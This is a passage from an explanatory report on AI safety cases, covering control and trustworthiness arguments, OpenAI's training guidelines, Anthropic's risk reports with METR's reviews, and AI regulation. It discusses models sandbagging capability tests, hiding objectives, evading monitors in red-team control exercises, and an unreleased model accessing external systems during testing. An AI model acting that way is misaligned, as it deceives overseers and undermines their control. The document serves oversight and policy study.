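If one claim is wrong, the case no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe. Another thousand tests would strengthen only the fourth claim. Before 2024, developers' reports contained threat scenarios, proxy tasks and scores, but often didn't explain how they were connected. The template requires developers to state these connections, so reviewers can see which one is weakest.

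### Arguments for models that are able to do harm

An inability argument claims that a model scores too low on capability tests to be dangerous. Once the model has the dangerous ability, the argument fails, and more testing can't fix it. In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a short item for Bloomberg, that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" cyber risk. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company's response when its models reached the next level, "critical". In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a "critical" model is one that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

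Inability arguments can still work for weaker models and for abilities that the strongest models lack. They are harder to make for a capable model that recognises tests, because it may deliberately score low. Interpretability could help in a limited way, by showing that a model represented the right answer but gave a wrong one.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted safety arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The last three can apply to a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and they require very different things from interpretability.

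A control argument claims that the safeguards around a model would stop it from causing a disaster even if it tried. Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that works inside a company and might leak secret data. A red team plays the part of a disloyal model and tries to get data past the monitors, and the developer measures how often it succeeds. The developer doesn't have to explain the model's algorithm. Even if one of the monitors is a probe, the developer needs to know only how often it catches the red team. However, the argument assumes that the red team attacks at least as cleverly as the model could, so it still depends on a claim about the limits of the model's ability.

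In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do great harm but will not. This is an absence claim, and it requires the most from interpretability. Behavioural tests support it only to the extent that the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Researchers would have to show that the model contains no mechanism for pursuing a hidden aim, or at least search for one with a method that has a known and high chance of finding it, which they do not yet have.

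In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers they have good reason to trust. If an adviser says that a new system is safe, the developer still has the difficult task of proving that the adviser is trustworthy. This requires evidence that the adviser is honest and competent, including on questions people cannot check. Interpretability would have to help show that the adviser's stated conclusion matches what it worked out internally.

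### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The cyber template covers the decision to release a model, but risks can arise before then. According to eWeek, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing in 2026. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

About six weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

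According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines say the documentation has to cover how training might teach the model bad behaviour, how well the sandbox contains it, and how the company monitors it. A colleague who did not help write the safety case then looks for flaws in its argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

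Some rules take effect without a meeting. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI has to start its plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by rerunning parts of the process with something removed or resampled, and OpenAI publishes the findings.

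None of the measures that 卜 lists depends on explaining the model's internal computation. Most follow a control argument, in which developers assume that the model may misbehave and try to contain or catch it. The monitoring has to catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, which developers can measure with examples, but they have no comparable way to measure how much unknown misbehaviour it would miss. The dissent report is a sensible safeguard against a team that has convinced itself that the model is safe, although the report's writers and the leaders who hold the vetoes all work for the company that wants the model.

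### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a safety case because they argue for a stated level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own accord that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The argument combined moderate confidence that the models had no consistent dangerous goals with evidence that they could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. Because neither point was sufficient alone, the report also examined the most plausible routes to harm one at a time.

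Anthropic had METR review the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant the conclusion to cover future models too, within a stated scope. This is efficient, but the case then depends on someone noticing when a new model falls outside that scope. A few months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

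The August 2026 report was much larger. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as 186 pages on three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Outsiders would find it hard to confirm or refute either rating because there is no agreed boundary between them.

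Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during the publication review. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. This can be reasonable, since reviewers may have their own reasons to accept a conclusion that the written argument does not establish, but the safety case then provides less of the support for that conclusion than it appears to.

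METR had much more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference in confidence between the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", without saying how close the figure was. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up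 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

Readers still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

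Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors must meet stricter independence rules. METR's disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence that it does not simply approve what it is given, but Anthropic was free to ignore that disagreement.

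A safety case also matters less if nothing has to happen when it fails. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of the company's scaling policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Claims too vague to verify

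Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable models would work against the people meant to control them. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, finds the companies' claims about loss of control too vague to verify or disprove cleanly.

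Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce evidence than check claims. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as possible so that readers don't have to trust the investigators' judgement. Companies could then copy one another's best practices, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, about six weeks later, shows how difficult this is, because the details that would help a competitor reproduce a safety practice can be close to those that would help it build a stronger model.

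In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to making safety cases a condition for further progress. The paper considers a scheme in which a company may deploy a model only if outside auditors find its safety argument convincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to let progress continue, so they might well approve a dangerous model. The scheme could also discourage companies from running the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

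Blocking releases would not address every danger either, because someone could steal an undeployed model or the methods for building one. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this concern because they apply during training, but they do not provide a convincing safety argument for a dangerous model.

Westover proposes instead to slow AI research now through regulation while a science of risk assessment develops, which would have major drawbacks of its own. Whether or not one accepts that proposal, a failed safety case is useful because the attempt to write it may reveal that a claim has no evidence behind it, or that a safeguard does not work as its owners believed. In 2026 outside testers found gaps in one company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

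### What the law accepts as evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) advised governments to consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. The main laws on the most capable models, in the European Union and three American states, instead rely mostly on published policies, tests and incident reports, and none requires evidence from a model's internals.

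| Law | What the largest developers have to produce | Evidence from model internals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluations with adversarial testing, risk assessments, incident reports | Allowed, not required |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, and a report on each model that justifies its release | Allowed, not required |
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Not mentioned |
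| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Not required |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If interpretability tools became part of the state of the art, this requirement could cover them without a new law. The Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so officials could in principle examine a model's internals themselves.

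Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The examples don't include interpretability, but the list is not exhaustive. The code also lists techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as possible safeguards, although nobody can yet provide such guarantees for a large model.

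The code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A developer has to explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. The last requirement is useful when users keep connecting a model to new tools.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and, for new models, to summarise the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also makes it a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to provoke deception. Reporting depends on the developer noticing the deception, and the law does not specify how to look for it.

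Companies can use one process to comply with several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used internally, where the concern is that a model could get around oversight.

The Illinois audits could add an outside check on whether companies keep their promises. How much they show about safety will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a company's records with its published framework can confirm that the company ran the tests it promised, but not that those tests would have caught a hidden objective.

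### The audit gap

In their May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu of the AI company Lexsi Labs argue that regulation now calls for evidence that present methods cannot supply. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to support claims about bias, robustness within stated limits, or the presence of an ability. But they think behavioural tests are not enough to show the absence of deception or hidden objectives, and that evidence from the model's internals is also needed. They say mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill this gap alone.

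The "audit gap" is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access that independent evaluators normally have. At the lowest level of access, an outsider can only send prompts and read the replies. Higher levels add documents about the model, then some internal data such as activations, and then the full weights and training data. The highest level is the privileged access of a state.

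Seth and Sankarapu applied this scale to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, scored best because it mostly sticks to properties that tests can measure. SB 53 got the worst rating, although they say it accepts developers' tests and documents as evidence, which outsiders can largely review. They rated it poorly because they think such evidence cannot support the claims it is meant to support, so the gap is between the evidence and the claim more than between two levels of access.

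It is also debatable how much assurance these laws are meant to provide. Under SB 53, a developer must describe and carry out its assessment of catastrophic risk, but it need not prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that lawmakers may have chosen procedural accountability on purpose, because absolute verification is impossible. Their warning is still fair if officials or the public take a completed report as proof that the model is safe. They want laws to state what tests can establish, and to set different standards for measurable properties and for claims that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent.

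### A pilot for evidence from model internals

Seth and Sankarapu also propose a voluntary trial. A developer would make a claim of a set form, for example that a model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons. The claim has to be one that an outside evaluator can test on examples the developer has not seen. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

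- A linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help. It needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out examples.
- An activation-patching experiment, in which researchers replace the activations of certain parts with others. Disabling the parts said to produce refusals should reduce the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, which should show that the pattern or circuit appeared during that training.

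The evaluator would repeat the work in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights from leaking. An independent body would set minimum thresholds beforehand so that the developer could not negotiate them down. The developer and evaluator would agree on a computing limit, perhaps one day on a single high-end AI chip. The evaluator would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

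Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights is not yet practical in secure enclaves, and developers may not want to give outsiders the version of a model from before safety training. So the pilot could start with models much smaller than the largest ones.

The pilot's design also leaves out the hardest claims. It covers claims like "this model refuses requests for biological weapons", where each test prompt has a right answer. No such answers exist for testing the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A successful pilot would show that an outsider can reproduce a developer's internal evidence, and might explain why the model refuses, but it would not show that the same approach can rule out a hidden objective that nobody has specified.

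Seth and Sankarapu respond to the objection that tests and safety cases are enough in aviation and medicine. They say that engineers and doctors know more about how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which those products operate. They answer the objection that interpretability is too immature by saying that this is why the trial should be voluntary. Supporters of wider access argue that evaluators mainly need to see more. Seth and Sankarapu agree that access matters, but point out that superposition would make a model hard to interpret even for someone with all its weights.

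Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that officials might replace weak behavioural evidence with equally weak mechanistic evidence that looks more scientific. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information it reads, and a developer could train a model to have a neat "refusal" pattern that has little effect in practice. They would therefore require the probe, the patching experiment and the training comparison to agree. This makes some mistakes less likely, since patching tests cause and effect while a probe does not. But all three could miss the same problem if they relied on the same kinds of prompts.

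A control argument aims to limit the harm a model can do, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this depends on the safeguards holding and doesn't show what the model's objectives are. They want developers to combine it with evidence that does. If the pilot cannot make internal evidence reproducible, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.
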